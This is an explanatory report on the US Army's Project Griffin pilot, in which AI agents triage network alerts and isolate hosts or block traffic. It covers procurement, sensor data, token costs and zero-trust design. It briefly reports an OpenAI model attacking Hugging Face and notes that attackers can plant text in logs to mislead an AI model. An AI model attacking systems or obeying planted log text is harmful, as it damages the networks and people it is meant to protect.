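# Project Griffin: the US Army's plan for AI agents that defend its networks

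## What is Project Griffin and how far has it got?

Project Griffin is a United States Army pilot to build AI agents that will defend the Army's computer networks. An AI agent is a program in which an AI model uses software tools to pursue a task over several steps. Army officials say the project is needed because the Army's sensors (software or devices that record and report activity on a network or computer) produce more data than its analysts can work through, and because AI lets attackers move faster than people can respond. The Army's name for the capability it wants is the Intelligent Response and Orchestration Node, or IRON. The Army asked industry for proposals on 20 August 2026, and in the last week of October it announced that it had chosen Amazon Web Services and World Wide Technology for a pilot worth $2.6 million in total.

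IRON's work would begin with an alert, a notice from a sensor or detection tool that some activity may be hostile. Many alerts are false positives, meaning that there was no attack. In the solicitation notice, reprinted in Intelligence Community News' *Army seeks Project Griffin*, the Army asks for a system that can take in alerts from various sources in near real time and tell genuine threats from false positives. The system must also automatically carry out defensive actions, such as blocking hostile traffic or isolating a host (cutting a computer off from the rest of the network), and open or update a service ticket for every action so that a complete record remains. IRON would send commands for these actions to policy enforcement points (PEPs), the existing tools that carry out security decisions. These include firewalls and the systems that manage endpoints, which are the computers,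 servers and other devices connected to the network.

All this would happen on the Army's portion of the Department of War Information Network (DoWIN), which comprises all the US military's networks. Many officials and reporters still call it by its older name, DODIN. US Army Cyber Command (ARCYBER), which operates and defends the Army's networks, is to run the finished capability. The notice gives only an outline of IRON. A press account of the solicitation itself adds technical requirements, and officials have said more at conferences and in interviews.

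Both of the Army's reasons rest largely on its own statements, though there is some detail to support the first. *Speed as a Weapon* (Garrett, 2026), an article ARCYBER published about its own tools, describes Gabriel Nimbus, the Army's big-data platform for network defence. Capt. Ryan Brown, who works on the platform, said in the article that it was hard to make sense of so much data at a useful speed. ARCYBER therefore added NimbusAI, an AI layer that presents already identified threats to a soldier, who decides how to intercept them. The Army now wants to speed up the response, which NimbusAI leaves to humans. In April, Brandon Pugh, principal cyber advisor to the secretary of the Army, said "We're fantastic at leveraging AI for detection" and that the question was how to add agents that also act (Breaking Defense, *Army plans fast follow-up to AI cyber wargame with industry*). The notice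 gives no figure for how long the Army's analysts take to respond today, so it is harder to say how much time IRON would have to save.

### The exercise of April 2026

Project Griffin came out of a tabletop exercise, in which participants talk through an imagined crisis without touching a real network. The Army had tried the format in September 2025 with about 15 chief executives. That meeting led to Project ARIA (Army Rapid Implementation of Artificial Intelligence), which deals with AI models for units in the field, budget paperwork and supply chains. The Army announced ARIA's launch in *Harnessing AI for the future* (2026). Pugh wanted the same thing for cyber defence.

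On 27 April 2026 his office brought 14 executives to the Pentagon for half a day. The Army's account, *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense* (2026), lists Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks among the companies. Axios' *Army turns to tech giants to map out AI cyber defenses* names six more, including Darktrace, SentinelOne and Booz Allen Hamilton, and reports that two participants asked to stay anonymous. US Cyber Command, ARCYBER and the Army Cyber Institute at West Point also took part. The Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, designed the scenario and helped moderate.

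The scenario, according to Breaking Defense, was set in 2027. A confrontation in the Indo-Pacific has spread to the US military's networks, where the adversary uses AI to launch repeated salvos of attacks. The attacks adapt continuously to the Army's defences, arguably too fast for a human defender to keep up. The organisers asked the executives how AI agents could improve defence across the Army's networks, and how to deal with the weaknesses caused by mixing old and new systems that are modernised at different rates. "We are not here to develop new requirements from scratch," Pugh said, and the organisers asked for products that already existed.

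The scenario was timely. Axios noted that two AI models with advanced cyber abilities, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.4-Cyber, had come out earlier the same month. Lt. Gen. Christopher Eubank, who commands ARCYBER, told reporters that developments he had expected in 12 to 18 months had already arrived. He said it was now unrealistic to tell defenders to "patch faster".

The exercise is weak evidence, though, that AI agents would have stopped such an attack, because nobody simulated the attacks move by move. According to Breaking Defense, each executive in turn offered suggestions, and officers and officials then asked questions. The Army collected informed opinion, most of it from firms that sell AI or security tools. Eubank wrote down 19 points, none of them a product, and said that the biggest was the need to settle how much risk ARCYBER would accept from AI agents, and under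 what conditions.

Reports differ on how many firms were there. DefenseScoop's *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won't run up token costs*, from August, gives 15. The Army's account gives 14, as did Pugh at the TechNet Augusta conference on 19 August, according to *The Army Seeks Solutions To Respond Agentically to Cyber Threats* by AFCEA, the association that organises the conference. Fourteen is better supported. The figure of 15 may have been taken from the 2025 exercise by mistake.

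### Three projects out of some twenty ideas

The exercise produced a list of 17 to 20 capabilities or efforts worth pursuing, Pugh told Breaking Defense (*Army cyber defenses need ‘dedicated funding’ for AI, top official says*). The Army cut the list to three lines of effort and put them under one programme, the Army Rapid Development of Cyber Defense Systems (ARDS).

Project Griffin is the line of effort for responding to attacks. Another uses AI agents for deception. Pugh did not say what kind, but the April exercise had covered ways to lure and manipulate an adversary's AI agents, and security firms use the term for systems that feed attackers false information. In his conference talk, he tied this work to Panoptic Junction, an existing AI capability that he said already identifies potential threats well. The Army would now like it to take action as well. That would bring it close to Griffin's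 role, and officials have not explained publicly how the two would divide the work. The remaining line of effort uses AI agents to assess the security of the Army's own network and of its vendors. Pugh called it "purple teams", after the practice of having attackers (a red team) and defenders (a blue team) work together to find weaknesses.

The programme's name is very likely ARDS, which appears in both the solicitation and Pugh's written statement from October. AFCEA calls it "ARDIS" and Breaking Defense calls it "ARDCS", each with a slightly different expansion. Both were reporting Pugh's spoken remarks and seem to have written down the acronym by ear.

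Pugh has asked for monthly updates on each line of effort, attended by the people who can remove obstacles. Money is one likely obstacle. He told Breaking Defense that AI for cyber defence now needs dedicated funding, possibly from outside the Army, because ARCYBER cannot pay for the work from its operating budget alone.

### The solicitation and the awards

The Army released the solicitation on Thursday 20 August and gave firms one week, until 5 p.m. on 27 August, to submit solution briefs, the written first-round proposals. The contracting office could move this fast partly because it used the Army Open Solicitation, a standing arrangement for issuing calls that the Army describes in *Army Open Solicitation* as a consistent channel for vendors to present new ideas. The day before the release, Pugh had said he did not want a call that stayed "open for months". He also said, "We may or may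 not come out with a pilot."

Wayne Sok, the Army's product manager for defensive cyber warfare, told firms at the conference that the Army responds to threats at human speed and needs to respond at machine speed. He expected Project Griffin to combine multiple solutions. He also asked firms to help keep down the cost of running the AI models and ensure that attackers could not use the agents to get into the network. An OpenAI model had recently attacked the machine-learning company Hugging Face, an incident Sok called a "reality check".

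The notice describes IRON as an "autonomous, AI-driven capability", but Pugh was more cautious. He spoke of agents that would respond "in conjunction with a human operator", and only "perhaps in the future" on their own. These descriptions may be compatible if the pilot starts with people closely involved and reduces their role later, but neither the notice nor Pugh's remarks set out such a plan.

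The Army received more than 100 submissions. It narrowed them to ten companies and then to two, Pugh said on 12 October at the annual meeting of the Association of the United States Army, as reported in *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (Lawrence, 2026). The solicitation had allowed the Army to limit the second of three phases, the pitches, to seven firms. Pugh did not name the winners but said the announcement would come that Friday, 16 October. It came in the week of 26 October instead. *Army taps AWS and WWT to boost AI-enabled cybersecurity initiative* (Harper, 2026) identified the two as Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud-computing business, and World Wide Technology (WWT), which supplies and integrates technology for large organisations.

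Amazon Web Services took part in April. WWT is not among the twelve publicly named participants, though it could be one of the two that asked for anonymity. A WWT executive has said that the company is working with a partner, Crogl, and called the work a prototype. Amazon Web Services did not immediately respond to Harper's request for comment, so its role in the project is not yet known.

The two vendors' contracts are worth a combined $2.6 million. In August, Smith (2026), in *Leidos Awarded $301M Army Contract for 24/7 Cyber Defense*, reported on a follow-on contract worth more than a hundred times as much, for continuous monitoring and new cyber defence capabilities. That contract covers different work, and a small first contract is normal for a prototype. But $2.6 million split between two vendors is enough for a trial and would not plausibly cover a system that defends the Army's whole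 network. Fielding one would need much more money, presumably from the dedicated funding that Pugh wants.

Two firms were chosen less than seven weeks after the deadline for briefs, which is fast for military procurement. But the announcement came six months after the April exercise, and in May the Army had spoken of piloting promising tools within 30 to 90 days.

In the October statements, Pugh also uses different terms, referring to "SI-enabled cyber tools" and "agentic SI". SI stands for super intelligence, which Harper explains is the Trump administration's preferred name for artificial intelligence. An official release reprinted by Soldier Systems (2026) also uses the term, as it comes from the department's "Super Intelligence Office". Researchers generally reserve the term for AI that far exceeds human ability, and nothing in the public description of IRON requires that. In August the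 Army had asked for the same capability under the label "Agentic Artificial Intelligence". Pugh also mentions tools to "detect, divert and deceive" attackers. The deception probably belongs to ARDS as a whole, since deception is not among the requirements in the IRON notice.

### Who is in charge of what

Several offices share responsibility for Project Griffin. Pugh, the principal cyber advisor, advises the Army's secretary and chief of staff and certifies the cyber budget. His office hosted the exercise and chose the lines of effort but does not manage the contracts.

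Col. David Bergmann, the Army's project manager for cyber warfare, leads the pilot. His office is part of the organisation that buys the Army's intelligence and electronic warfare systems, and it oversees Sok's defensive cyber warfare office. The Army Contracting Command at Aberdeen Proving Ground, in Maryland, issued the solicitation on their behalf.

ARCYBER is the user of Project Griffin. Eubank said in October that a unit named Task Force Secure, led by a lieutenant colonel, will run the capability. Task Force Secure is separate from Task Force Lexington, which builds ARCYBER's own AI agents and has no announced role in Project Griffin.

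### What the Army has not published

As of early December 2026 the public record has these gaps:

- the AI models on which the agents will run;
- what each of the two firms must deliver, and how they divide the $2.6 million;
- the sites and parts of the network where the Army will test IRON;
- the schedule, including any date for a decision on wider use;
- the names of the eight finalists that the Army turned down;
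- any test results.

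## What do the Army's sensors produce, and what would the agents read?

The Army's sensors produce a constant stream of small records, each describing one event on a computer or network. Nearly all describe ordinary work. Detection tools search the stream for signs of an attack and issue alerts, and IRON would start from those alerts.

### The main kinds of record

The Army does not publish its logs, so the records below are made up. They follow a single incident and use fields similar to those in commercial security tools.

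| Source | Example record | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Endpoint event | `14:02:11 host=WS-0417 user=jdoe parent=winword.exe process=powershell.exe` | On a workstation, Microsoft Word started PowerShell, a program for running commands |
| Network traffic record | `14:02:13 src=10.20.4.17 dst=203.0.113.50 port=443 sent=1840 received=912` | The workstation exchanged under 3 kilobytes with an outside address |
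| Firewall log | `14:02:13 action=allow rule=web-out src=10.20.4.17 dst=203.0.113.50` | The firewall let the connection through as ordinary web traffic |
| Login log | `14:09:40 server=FS-02 user=jdoe from=WS-0417 result=success` | Seven minutes later, the same user's account logged in to a file server |
| Vulnerability scan | `28-Nov host=FS-02 finding=missing-update severity=high status=open` | A scan some days earlier had found that the server lacked a security update |

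Endpoint events give the most detail, because they show which program started which, but they exist only for computers with a sensor installed. A network traffic record gives the two parties, the time and the amount of data, but not the content. Full copies of the traffic would reveal more, but they take up far more storage, and encryption hides much of their content.

Login logs matter because an attacker with a stolen password looks much like a member of staff. The Army also runs a User Activity Monitoring programme to counter insider threats. It monitors for unusual access by users, unauthorised devices and abnormal behaviour on websites, according to *PM Defensive Cyber Operations Aligns with Continuous Transformation* (Morgan, 2025). Unlike the other sources, a vulnerability scan describes a weakness, which may have existed for months without anyone exploiting it.

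No single record in the table proves an attack. Word might have started PowerShell because someone's spreadsheet template needs it, and the user might have logged in to the server to fetch a file. The five records look suspicious together, but they would probably start out in several different systems.

### How events become alerts

Software first converts the records to a common format, so a field called "src" in one product and "client_ip" in another gets a single name. Detection rules then check the converted records. Some match a known hostile file or address. Others count events, such as fifty failed logins in a minute, or detect a sequence of events. In the example, a rule might issue an alert whenever an Office program starts a command tool and the same computer contacts an unfamiliar address within a minute.

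Machine learning can find patterns that are hard to write as rules. The Army's Network Enterprise Technology Command (NETCOM), which runs the Army's networks day to day, opened an analytics platform called Edge in October 2024. One of Edge's first uses was to look for network beacons (Landin, 2025, *Data-driven innovations in AI/ML capabilities are forging NETCOM's future*). Beacons are the short, repeated connections through which malicious software checks in with whoever controls it. Each connection looks harmless, but the regular timing reveals them.

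The resulting alert might look like this:

`alert=88213 severity=high rule=office-shell-outbound host=WS-0417 user=jdoe events=2`

The alert is much shorter than the data behind it. It also leaves out the login and the missing update, because the rule did not check for them. An analyst has to search other logs to find them, which is slow when there are thousands of alerts.

Many organisations combine these steps in a security information and event management system (SIEM), which collects records, runs the rules and lists the alerts. According to Archer (2026), *NETCOM pushes global integration to secure Army’s cyber edge*, NETCOM provides the Army with a unified SIEM and an endpoint security service. The Army has not said which systems IRON will take its alerts from, but these two are obvious candidates.

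### IRON would sit above the detection tools

In the notice that Intelligence Community News reprinted, the Army describes IRON's input as "security alerts from various sources". The Army calls IRON a "context filter" and wants it to act when hostile behaviour or anomalous conditions "meet specified thresholds". On that description, existing tools would still process the raw data first, and IRON would work on the alerts they pass on. DefenseScoop described the input more broadly, writing that the agents will "ingest feeds from the service's vast array of network sensors", which a reader could easily take to mean that AI models will read all of the Army's traffic.

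An agent would probably read some raw data too. To judge whether alert 88213 was genuine, it would need to look up the login and the scan result, as an analyst would. The little that is known about the pilot fits this. Harper quoted a World Wide Technology executive who wrote that the firm and its partner Crogl will connect AI agents with "the tools and data cyber teams rely on". They will use APIs, which let one program request data from another, and MCP (Model Context Protocol), a standard way to connect AI models to software. Agents with such connections can fetch a few records when they need them. The executive did not say which records they would fetch.

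Under this design, IRON has nothing to investigate if the tools below it raise no alert about an intruder, however good its AI model is. The Army does not ask in the notice for a system that searches for undetected intruders. It has other tools for that, including Panoptic Junction.

### Gabriel Nimbus, NimbusAI and GuardianGPT

Gabriel Nimbus takes in raw data. An Army product manager said at a conference in November 2021 that the platform enriches this data and stores it for analysis, AFCEA reported. Enriching a record means adding facts to it, such as who owns an address. The platform builds on an open-source system from the Defense Information Systems Agency, which supports the Pentagon's shared networks. Analysts use it to investigate incidents, monitor users and hunt for intruders that no rule has detected.

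Morgan writes that Gabriel Nimbus also uses machine learning to detect malicious actors and report threats. It could therefore be one of the "various sources" of IRON's alerts, as well as a place where agents look up the background to an alert. The Army has not said that it will be either.

ARCYBER has added two AI tools to the platform. Garrett describes NimbusAI as a "workflow engine" and GuardianGPT as a conversational interface. Together they let soldiers search the data in ordinary language and turn the results into briefings for commanders. A soldier might ask which computers contacted 203.0.113.50 that day instead of writing a database query. Capt. Brown said that NimbusAI "empowers one analyst to act as many". ARCYBER's article has no measurements to support this, such as how long an investigation took before and after NimbusAI was added.

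### How much data there is

The clearest published figures are for endpoints. ECS, the contractor that runs the Army's endpoint security service, says in a marketing sheet, *Army Endpoint Security Solution 2.0* (2025), that the service covers 750,000 desktops, servers and virtual machines and blocks 1.5 million malicious events a month. That is about 50,000 a day, or an average of two a month for each endpoint.

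Maj. Gen. Jacqueline McPhail, who commands NETCOM, said in August 2026 that its systems face 1.2 million cyber attacks a day, according to AFCEA's *The Army Positions Its Networks, IT and Schoolhouse for a Complicated Future*. That is 24 times the contractor's figure, probably because the two figures measure different things. An automated probe that a firewall blocks at the edge of the network can count as an attack even though it never reaches an endpoint.

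Neither number is a count of alerts. The contractor's total covers events that the tools have already blocked, many of which may need no further attention. On the stored data, Garrett says only that soldiers sift through "petabytes" (a petabyte is a million gigabytes). The Army does not appear to have published how many alerts its analysts receive in a day, the number that would matter most for IRON's design and cost. As a rough commercial comparison, *Carbon Filter*, a research paper on sorting endpoint alerts, reports that a single customer of an endpoint security product can face tens of millions of alerts a day.

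### Old equipment and uneven networks

Some parts of the Army's network produce much better data than others. In AFCEA's *Big Data Enables Artificial Intelligence on Army Networks*, Lt. Gen. Maria Barrett, a former commander of ARCYBER, said her command had to respond to incidents on networks that other Army organisations ran separately. Some of these networks lacked the right sensors or enough data, so her staff had to generate the data after the incident. "It's like walking into an empty room," she said. According to Federal News Network, cyber protection teams can take a portable kit to the site to collect data, and some of it goes into Gabriel Nimbus. The kit cannot recover events that went unrecorded before it arrived.

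Barrett traced the patchwork to the Army's early use of the Pentagon's unclassified and secret networks. Some products could not handle the scale, so organisations set up separate enclaves and connected them later. The Army has since been merging these into one network. Barrett said it had doubled Gabriel Nimbus's storage and the number of endpoints that send logs to the platform in near real time, but she gave no totals. The Army's data is still not uniform. In August 2026 its acting chief information officer, Gabriele Chiulli, spoke of "hundreds, maybe even thousands of systems" and said the Army still needed to decide which data sources are authoritative.

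The age of the equipment makes the problem worse. *Decades of delayed maintenance has left Pentagon networks in 'potential peril'* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that Lt. Gen. Paul Stanton, who leads the Pentagon's cyber defence command, said in September that the military had put off maintenance of its networks for three decades. Stanton was talking about vulnerability to attack, but it is fairly safe to infer that the delay also affects data, because old equipment often cannot run a modern endpoint sensor and may log less detail.

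Small faults in the data can mislead an agent badly. If the clock on the file server in the example runs ten minutes slow, the login appears at 13:59:40, before Word started PowerShell, and no longer looks like a consequence of it. If two formerly separate networks both use the address 10.20.4.17, an agent that matches records by address alone could cut off the wrong computer. Attackers can also plant text in logs to mislead an AI model, but that is more a security problem than a data quality problem.

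Missing data is harder to notice than wrong data. An agent that finds no suspicious logins may have checked a complete log or one with half the servers missing. Unless it can distinguish the two, it will tend to be equally confident in both cases. A careful design would give the agent a list of the sensors that were working at the time. The public description of IRON doesn't cover this.

### Why the Army worries about token cost

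Companies usually charge for AI models by the token, a unit of text often shorter than a word, and they count both the text a model reads and the text it writes. Logs take a lot of tokens because models split addresses, file names and codes into many pieces.

The demand to limit tokens comes from Wayne Sok, as the notice does not mention them. He told firms in August that the Army would "have a problem" with a pilot that looked great and then had "an inflated cost at the end". The concern goes beyond cyber defence. Chiulli said Army leaders joke about having to come to him for tokens, because demand across a force of over a million people is outpacing resources.

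The design matters because having agents read every alert could be expensive. Suppose, for a rough calculation, that IRON receives one million alerts a day, an agent uses 5,000 tokens to read and assess each one, and a million tokens cost $2. The Army would then use 5 billion tokens a day and pay $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year, which is more than the $2.6 million for the entire pilot.

Having a model read all the raw data would cost far more. If each of the 750,000 endpoints produced 10,000 events a day, at 100 tokens per event, reading them would cost $1.5 million a day. Even if those guesses are ten times too high, sending every event to a language model would make no sense.

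The usual remedy is to put a cheap filter in front of the expensive model. Elastic, whose search software is part of the Army's endpoint platform, argues that most false positives an experienced security team sees follow known patterns, which ordinary code can recognise without using tokens. An example would be the weekly alert triggered when the Army's own vulnerability scanner probes the network. If a filter closes 99% of the alerts, 10,000 remain. An agent could then use 100,000 tokens on each, enough to search several logs and write up its findings. This would cost $2,000 a day in total.

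The saving depends heavily on that 99%. In this example, a full investigation uses twenty times as many tokens as a quick reading, so the saving disappears if the filter passes on more than 5% of the alerts.

| Design | Alerts the agent handles per day | Cost per day | Cost per year |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Quick reading of every alert | 1,000,000 | $10,000 | $3.65 million |
| Full investigation of 1% | 10,000 | $2,000 | $0.73 million |
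| Full investigation of 5% | 50,000 | $10,000 | $3.65 million |
| Full investigation of 18% | 180,000 | $36,000 | $13.1 million |

Published results suggest that 99% is ambitious. The filter in *Carbon Filter* removes more than 82% of false alerts. If nearly all alerts are false, about 18% would remain, as in the last row. In Zane's thesis on an AI agent for investigating alerts, a filter based on known false positives closed only 15% of 60 real alerts. A larger reduction may be possible where most alerts are noise. *Cerebro* (Popper, 2026) reports that only about 2% of several thousand daily findings at the AI company Writer required action. But a filter would have to be nearly perfect to pass on only those 2%, and Army networks may produce a different mix.

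The price is also uncertain, because the $2 per million tokens is a round number for the example and actual prices differ widely between models. Providers also tend to charge more for the text a model writes than for the text it reads. At $2 per million, an investigation of 100,000 tokens costs 20 cents. In *What do the tokens in an AI SOC cost?* (a SOC is a security operations centre), the security company RunReveal found that its own investigations cost about $2 per alert, ten times as much. At that rate, even 10,000 investigations a day would cost $7.3 million a year.

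Zane's system took an average of 233 seconds per alert, so 10,000 investigations a day would keep about 27 agents busy around the clock, and a million would need about 2,700. Four minutes is also a long wait if an attacker is already moving through the network, so the agents would have to investigate the most urgent alerts first.

A strict filter saves money by closing alerts without sending them to an agent, but some of those alerts may be real attacks. The Army could check for this by fully investigating a random one in a thousand of the closed alerts. In the example, that would be 990 alerts a day, at a cost of about $200. But the check would find errors slowly. If the filter wrongly closed 100 genuine alerts every day, the sample would catch one about every ten days.

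## How does an alert become a defensive action?

An alert that gets past the filters would go through roughly six steps: IRON would receive it, gather context, judge whether the attack is real, check the result against thresholds and policy, send a command to a policy enforcement point (PEP), and record the action in a service ticket. The Army has published all these elements, but not as a numbered sequence, so the order here is inferred from the notice in Intelligence Community News and DefenseScoop's account of the solicitation.

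The notice and DefenseScoop place the threshold at different points, so there are probably two checks. In the notice, suspicious behaviour must reach a threshold before IRON analyses the context. DefenseScoop describes "confidence thresholds" that determine how strong a response IRON may make, and IRON could apply those only after weighing the evidence.

### An invented case: a stolen password

This case is invented, including the record formats, scores and policy. A clerk opens an attachment that installs a malicious program on her laptop, LT-2209. The program copies a password saved in her browser. The attacker then uses the password to log in to three servers from the laptop, and a detection rule for first-time logins issues an alert.

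| Step | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Receive the alert | `09:14:30 alert=90417 rule=new-server-logins host=LT-2209 user=rlee servers=3` | An open case about one laptop and one account |
| 2. Gather context | Endpoint events, 90 days of logins, the equipment list, service tickets | An unknown program read the browser's saved passwords at 09:12; the account had never used these servers; LT-2209 is an office laptop; no ticket explains the logins |
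| 3. Judge the threat | The alert and the findings from step 2 | `verdict=genuine confidence=0.94` |
| 4. Check threshold and policy | The verdict, the device type and the proposed action, `isolate` | `allowed`, because the policy lets IRON isolate an office laptop at 0.90 or above |
| 5. Send the command | `action=isolate device=LT-2209 type=full` | `09:18:35 status=succeeded` |
| 6. Update the ticket | The alert, findings, verdict, command and result | `ticket=INC-55102 status=contained next=analyst` |

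Most of the work is in step 2. The alert alone might only mean that the clerk started new duties that morning. The endpoint event makes that much less likely, because few programs besides the browser have a good reason to read its saved passwords. A ticket granting her access to the three servers would explain the logins, but not the unknown program.

The Army has not published how IRON should express its judgement, so the score of 0.94 is an assumption. However, applying a confidence threshold requires some similar measure.

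Step 4 keeps the verdict separate from permission to act. At the same score of 0.94, the policy might let IRON isolate a laptop but require a person to approve isolating a server that runs a supply system. The Army also wants a kill switch for pending actions and an undo function for completed ones.

Step 5 is largely mechanical, as existing software shows. Cisco's *Microsoft Defender for Endpoint* describes a module that prepares its authorisation, sends Defender a request to isolate a machine and reports an error if the request fails. The module needs a specific permission, `Machine.Isolate`, so an administrator could let a program isolate computers without giving it all of Defender's other powers. The request could succeed even if IRON had picked the wrong laptop in step 2, because success shows only that Defender accepted or carried out the request.

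Ideally, IRON would open the ticket before step 5 and add the result in step 6. Otherwise, a crash between the two steps could leave a laptop cut off with no record of why.

### Deciding and enforcing in a zero-trust network

IRON is to operate under a zero-trust model, DefenseScoop reports. In such a network, the owner assumes that an attacker may already be inside and does not trust a request merely because it comes from an internal computer. NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, sets out the design in *Zero Trust Architecture*. It separates the decision from its enforcement:

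- The **policy engine** decides whether to grant, deny or revoke access to a resource.
- The **policy administrator** carries out that decision by sending commands.
- The **policy enforcement point** opens, monitors and closes the connection.

NIST's *Glossary* groups the policy engine and the policy administrator together as the policy decision point. Suppose an employee's laptop requests access to a personnel database. The policy enforcement point (PEP) forwards the request, the engine checks the user, the device and the policy, and the administrator sends the PEP a command to open or refuse the connection. Separating decisions from enforcement lets an organisation change how it makes decisions without replacing its firewalls.

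The Army has not said where IRON fits in this design. It calls IRON a "core decision-making context filter" that acts through "established" PEPs, which suggests IRON would do the work of both the engine and the administrator. Existing tools would carry out its decisions.

IRON's process does not match NIST's exactly. NIST's usually starts with a request for access, whereas IRON's starts with an alert, when the attacker may already have access. NIST's policy administrator can also end a connection because of a security alert, and IRON would mostly do that part of the job. The Army also uses the term PEP more broadly. NIST's PEPs control connections, but the Army wants IRON to patch vulnerabilities through its PEPs too, which changes the computer itself.

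IRON might instead sit beside the decision point. The National Security Agency's guidance on carrying out the department's zero-trust framework, *Automation and Orchestration Pillar*, includes a scenario in which automation software responds to a threat by adjusting the rules of both the decision points and the PEPs. If IRON worked like this, another system would still make the everyday access decisions, using rules that IRON could change. Mistakes could then affect more people, because a bad firewall rule can block everyone whose traffic matches it, while wrongly isolating LT-2209 affects one clerk.

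IRON's confidence thresholds also resemble a method that NIST describes for zero-trust systems, in which the engine combines weighted evidence into a score and compares it with a threshold. But NIST's score measures trust, so the system refuses a request with too little evidence in its favour. IRON's score would presumably measure how likely an attack is, so if there were too little evidence against a computer, IRON would leave it connected or ask a person. IRON could not make up for weak access controls elsewhere on the network.

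NIST recommends taking past behaviour into account where possible. In its example, a personnel employee who normally opens 20 to 30 records a day suddenly requests more than 100, and the system raises an alert, even though each request might look acceptable alone. Similarly, the clerk's three servers look unusual only when compared with the earlier logins. NIST also warns of an initial "tuning" phase in which the system refuses legitimate requests. IRON will probably need one too, and its mistakes during that time could cut off working computers.

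In NIST's design, the engine logs every decision to approve or deny a request. The Army's notice requires a ticket only for "every action taken". Read literally, this wording would let IRON dismiss an alert as a false positive without opening a ticket, which would make it harder for analysts to discover attacks it had missed. The unpublished requirements may cover this.

### What Defender and Tychon can do to a computer

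The solicitation names Microsoft Defender and Tychon as examples of PEPs, according to DefenseScoop, which describes Defender as an antivirus tool. The powers IRON would need belong to Defender for Endpoint, a broader product that lets an organisation monitor and control its computers centrally. Microsoft's documentation lists these actions, among others:

| Action | Effect |
|---|---|
| Isolate device | Cuts the computer off from the network but keeps its connection to Defender |
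| Contain device | Makes other computers that run Defender refuse connections with it |
| Restrict app execution | Lets only programs with a Microsoft-issued signature run |
| Run antivirus scan | Searches the computer for known malicious software |
| Start live response | Opens a remote session in which an analyst can run commands |
| Collect investigation package | Gathers evidence, such as running programs and network connections |

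Isolation leaves the computer switched on. Microsoft's *Explain device actions* notes that Defender keeps monitoring it over a connection that an analyst can also use to release it. Selective isolation can leave Outlook and Teams working. That would let an analyst contact the clerk on her laptop, but the attacker might also be able to use her email.

Defender can also isolate a computer without waiting for an analyst. Microsoft published the timings of an attack on QNET, a direct-selling company, in which a user opened a malicious file. Defender isolated the computer 128 seconds after the first alerts. It took 102 seconds to correlate the alerts and choose a response, another 14 to start the isolation, and 12 to carry it out. Speeding up the last step would have saved at most 12 seconds. On average, the agent in Zane's thesis took more than twice as long to investigate an alert as Defender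 took to decide here. Microsoft picked the case to promote the feature, so 128 seconds may not be typical.

Microsoft says it keeps the precision of these isolation decisions at 99%. At that rate, about one in every 100 computers that Defender isolates would not have been compromised. Precision doesn't measure how many attacks Defender misses, and Microsoft doesn't say how many cases the figure is based on. The feature currently covers only workstations, and each isolation has a time limit.

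If Defender can already do this, IRON's advantage would have to come from evidence that Defender lacks. In the QNET case, both initial alerts came from Defender's detection engines. IRON could add firewall records, service tickets and alerts from other products. The Army would also need to decide which system takes precedence, so that IRON does not release a computer that Defender has just isolated for a good reason.

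Defender for Endpoint is already in use on US military networks. *DISA launches advanced endpoint detection for cyber defense in Endguard* (Probst, 2025) describes a Defense Information Systems Agency monitoring service that relies on it. In a simulated exercise for US European Command, Defender detected all of the mock attackers' endpoint attacks and 94% of their individual activities. The agency also credits live response with cutting analysts' response times "from hours to seconds", but gives no measurements. These results support the choice of Defender as a tool, but they do not test whether an AI agent would isolate the right computers.

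Less public information is available about Tychon. NIST's *Threat Landscape Visualization with Atlas* shows it as a source of data on known software vulnerabilities. AFCEA's *TNCyber 2026 Innovation Showcase* (2026) lists a Tychon co-founder as presenting on cryptographic discovery, which means finding out what encryption an organisation's systems use. Both uses involve inspecting computers rather than acting on them. But DefenseScoop calls Tychon an endpoint management system, and such systems can usually install updates, change settings and run scripts. IRON's patching commands may therefore go through Tychon, though this is an inference from the type of product.

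The Army wants IRON to use open API standards, which should make it easier to connect to products from different vendors. But the mix of old and new networks still makes it hard to apply one policy everywhere. US Cyber Command's Cyber Protection Condition (CPCON) scale sets how strictly military networks should be defended. *Towards Centralized Orchestration of Cyber Protection Condition (CPCON)* (Xie, Mayo and McCanless, 2025) describes the scale's implementation as largely manual, inconsistent and error-prone, and presents a prototype that enforces the levels from a central point. IRON would face a similar problem whenever it had to turn one decision into commands for several tools.

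### Which of the seven functions are public?

IRON's commands cover seven functions "for now", DefenseScoop reports, "from the ability to impose temporary firewall blocks to patching vulnerabilities." It does not name the other five. With the two examples in the notice, these actions are public:

| Action | Where it appears | What it would do |
|---|---|---|
| Isolate a host | The notice | Cut a computer off from the rest of the network |
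| Block malicious traffic | The notice | Stop particular connections while leaving others open |
| Impose a temporary firewall block | DefenseScoop | Stop connections at a firewall for a limited time |
| Patch a vulnerability | DefenseScoop | Install an update or other fix for a known weakness |

Blocking traffic and temporarily blocking it at a firewall may be the same function, since traffic is usually blocked at a firewall, so three or four other functions are not public. Security products can commonly disable an account, stop a program or quarantine a file, but nothing published shows that the Army chose any of these.

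The missing functions matter in the clerk's case because an attacker who has already copied her stolen password elsewhere may still be able to log in from another computer after her laptop is isolated. Microsoft warns that isolating only the device or only the user leaves gaps. IRON would need a way to disable the account or end its open sessions, or a person would have to do it. The ticket in the example should therefore not mark the incident as closed.

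The known actions also have very different side effects. A temporary block ends by itself. Isolation is easy to reverse, but the user cannot work normally in the meantime. A patch may require a restart or break an application that depends on the old version, and removing it can be difficult. Patching also does little against an intruder who is already inside. It might keep them out of a second server, but someone would still have to remove them from the first.

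### How IRON would differ from existing automation

Security teams have long used software to automate such responses. Security orchestration, automation and response (SOAR) software connects security tools and runs playbooks, which are fixed sequences of steps for particular kinds of incident. Palo Alto Networks' *Microsoft Defender For Endpoint* describes a small playbook for isolating a computer. It accepts a device ID, host name or network address and a choice of full or selective isolation, with full as the default.

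Playbooks can do much more than that. In one NSA scenario, SOAR software receives an alert about unusual traffic, isolates the device, scans it for malicious software and notifies the security team. It also collects background on the user and the device, patches a vulnerable application, checks that the patch worked and blocks similar traffic across the network. The guidance also covers automatic tickets. Every public IRON action therefore already appears in the department's guidance on conventional automation, so the new part would be how IRON chooses among them.

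A simple playbook for the clerk's alert might look like this:

```
if rule is "new-server-logins" and servers >= 3:
    open ticket
    if device is an office laptop:
        isolate device
    else:
        notify analyst
```

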